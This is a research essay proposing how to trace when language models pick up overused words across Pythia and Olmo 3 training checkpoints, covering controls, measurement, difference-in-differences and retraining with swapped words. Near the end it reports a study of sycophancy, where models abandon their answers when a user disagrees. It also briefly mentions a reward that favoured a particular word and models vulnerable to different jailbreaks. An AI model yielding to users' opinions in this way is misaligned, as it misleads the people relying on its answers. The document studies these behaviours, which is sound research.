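A word-birth study would need two families of models. Pythia has early checkpoints and a training order that researchers can reconstruct, but its training ends with the base model. Olmo 3 has all the later stages but lacks the earliest checkpoints. Its 7-billion-parameter version is probably better for working out when a word appeared during mid-training. For the 32-billion-parameter version, Ettinger and colleagues ran mid-training twice in parallel and merged the two models, so the merged model has no single training order.

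The researchers would fix their list of words before looking at any checkpoint. The list should contain words that the finished open model overuses, which may not be the famous ones, and the researchers would confirm each candidate in a fresh batch of output. *Not X, but When* (2026) studied a Mandarin construction that commercial models used between 2.38 and 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 times in human text. Ten of 12 open checkpoints used it less than 0.5 times, so studying them would not have shown where the overuse began.

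Each word also needs controls that match it in frequency, number of tokens, part of speech and the kind of document it appears in. For "marinade", these would be other uncommon cooking words. With 99 controls, a word with nothing special about it would have a 1 in 100 chance of showing the largest rise in the group. The list should also include a few hundred rare strings to measure the effect of single exposures.

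To date a model's exposures to a word, researchers can search the training text for each occurrence and use the training order to find the step at which the model saw it. The count has to include all of the word's forms and the different ways they are tokenized.

**Measuring the word.** At every checkpoint, the researchers would take three measurements:

- the word's surprisal in human sentences that contain it, which shows whether the model has learned its normal use
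- its probability in human sentences where it would fit the grammar but the writer chose another word
- its rate in text that the model writes itself

The rate takes the most computation to measure. If a model writes a word five times per million tokens, it has to generate two million tokens to produce ten occurrences on average, and doing this for all of Pythia's checkpoints takes about 300 million. It takes less computation to record the probability the model gives the word at every position in its own text and add these probabilities up. The total estimates the number of occurrences, usually with less noise than counting them.

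To get the probability of a word with several tokens, researchers have to multiply the probabilities of its tokens. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues also add a closing token, such as a full stop, to each word they test. Without it, a high probability for "book" could include cases where the model was about to write "bookshop".

The settings must stay the same for every checkpoint. When Parikh ran the final version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on a local computer at reduced precision, its one-word answers were much more varied than those from the same model on a commercial service (3.57 bits compared with 1.90). The two had the same most common answer in only 58 of 96 categories. A change of that size between two checkpoints could easily be mistaken for an effect of training.

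**Estimating the effect of an exposure.** A word's probability can rise after an exposure because of the exposure or because the model is improving generally. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, separate the two with a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in trained texts) − (change in untrained texts)

Suppose the log-probability of a group of strings rises from −12.0 to −9.5 between the checkpoints before and after the model trains on them. Over the same period, similar strings that the model has not trained on rise from −12.1 to −10.9. The effect of exposure is 2.5 − 1.2 = 1.3, so exposure made the strings about 3.7 times as likely.

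The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the exposure. It also gives an average for a group rather than a result for a single string, so the study needs hundreds of strings. Lesci and colleagues applied it to whole batches of text in Pythia. They found that larger models memorise more strongly and for longer, and that the effect of a text depends on the learning rate and on when the text appears in training. Because the overall pattern was similar across model sizes, a low-compute pilot study on a small Pythia model would be worthwhile.

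Even so, widely spaced checkpoints would miss part of the effect. At the rate of forgetting in the experiment with invented facts, a 7-billion-parameter model would lose about 42% of its peak gain between the 10th and the 500th batch after an exposure.

### Removing or swapping the word

Following a word across checkpoints can show when it became common, but finding out why requires retraining the model. The researchers could delete the examples that contain the word, but this also deletes everything else in them. Swapping the word for one of its controls changes much less. If "labyrinth" replaced "serendipity" throughout Olmo's fine-tuning examples, and the retrained model answered "Pick a word" with "labyrinth", the examples would almost certainly be the cause.

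This is affordable for the later stages. *WildTrace* (2026) describes training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on its public data for supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The preference stage ran on eight GPUs. During reinforcement learning, the researchers recorded which prompts produced rollouts with different scores, since only those prompts change the model. A word study should also save the rollouts.

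Pretraining is harder to rerun. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price Ettinger and colleagues use, training the largest Olmo 3 model on 5.5 trillion tokens cost about $2 million. Training a model of the same size on their public sample of 150 billion tokens would cost roughly $53,000, and a 7-billion-parameter model perhaps a quarter of that. But a model trained on the sample would be different from the one whose habit the study is meant to explain. Resuming training from a checkpoint just before the suspicious text, and swapping the word in the remaining data, would usually be a better test.

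Each version also needs several runs, because a model's favourite word could depend on the random seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) repeated the post-training of a small Olmo 2 model with different seeds, and the resulting models were vulnerable to different jailbreaks. If the swap has no effect, the chance that every swapped run uses the word less than every original run is one in 20 with three runs of each version and one in 70 with four.

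### What each result would mean

The timing of the rise and the result of retraining should together point to one of four causes:

| Cause | When the word rises above its controls | What retraining should show |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining or mid-training text | Before the base model is finished, after many exposures in similar contexts | Swapping the word in that text transfers the habit to the other word |
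| Fine-tuning data | Between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning | Swapping it in the examples transfers the habit |
| Raters' choices | During preference training, if the preferred answers contain the word more often | The rise disappears if the word is equally common in preferred and rejected answers |
| Reward | During reinforcement learning, if high-scoring rollouts contain the word more often | The rise disappears if training gives the word no credit |

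If a word becomes more common during preference training, that would suggest the pairs of answers used in training caused the increase. It wouldn't necessarily mean that people like the word, because a model, rather than a person, may have chosen the better answer in each pair. To test people's preferences, researchers would have to show them pairs of answers that differ only in the word, which neither of Juzek and Ward's experiments did.

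Repeated runs could also show whether a word becomes more common because the reward favours it or by accident. If the reward favours a word, as OpenAI's did with "goblin", that word should become more common in every run, whereas accidental increases should involve different words in different runs. The RL-Zero versions of Olmo 3 are the best models for this test, because no fine-tuning examples or preferences could have introduced the word.

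The causes can also combine. Fine-tuning might make a word just common enough for a reward to act on it, in which case removing either the fine-tuning or the reward would prevent the habit. The study would have to test this by changing each one separately and then both together. Even if the word becomes less common in a later stage, an earlier stage could still have caused the habit. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) followed habits that the open Tülu 3 models had picked up from their fine-tuning data. Preference training and reinforcement learning strengthened some and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but generally didn't remove them.

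### What researchers have already done

Earlier work has carried out most parts of the study separately. Chang and Bergen, and later Michaelov and colleagues, followed ordinary words through pretraining, but they measured how well models predict human text, not which words they overuse. Kou and colleagues followed "wait" and Parikh followed "serendipity" through the later stages of training, without dating individual exposures or retraining a model. The experiments with "vermilion" and with invented biographies controlled the exposures, but they used text that the researchers had planted.

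The best evidence that the whole study is feasible comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency to give in to a user's opinion. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) measured it in 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining, across 30 open training histories. To make the checkpoints comparable, they wrote the model's first answer to a moral question themselves. They then had the user disagree and measured how much more often the model changed its answer than after a neutral remark.

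In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, disagreement raised the rate of changed answers by 24 percentage points at the end of the first stage of pretraining. After only 2,000 steps of mid-training, which introduced instructions into the data, the increase was 59 points. Use of "wait" also jumped during mid-training. Someone who studied only finished models might have attributed both habits to raters or rewards.

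Huang and Cai also recorded which questions each checkpoint gave in on. These changed a great deal during pretraining, even when the average rate was already high, and the finished model's pattern formed only in post-training. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, using the checkpoint after preference training to predict that pattern removed 85% of the prediction error, while using a model trained differently from the same base removed only 19%. A model might similarly overuse rare words from early on but settle on particular ones much later, so a word study should record each word's contexts as well as its overall rate.

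A rare word is harder to measure than sycophancy. Huang and Cai could get most of their results from the probabilities of two words at a fixed point in the reply, but a word like "marinade" can appear anywhere. They also didn't retrain any models with parts of the data removed.

"Serendipity" would be a sensible word to start with. Few of Olmo's fine-tuning examples contain it, so swapping it is easy, and the fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model gave it often enough that a drop to almost nothing would be obvious in 200 answers. The smaller Olmo model would take less compute to retrain, but it never gave the word, so there may be no overuse to remove.
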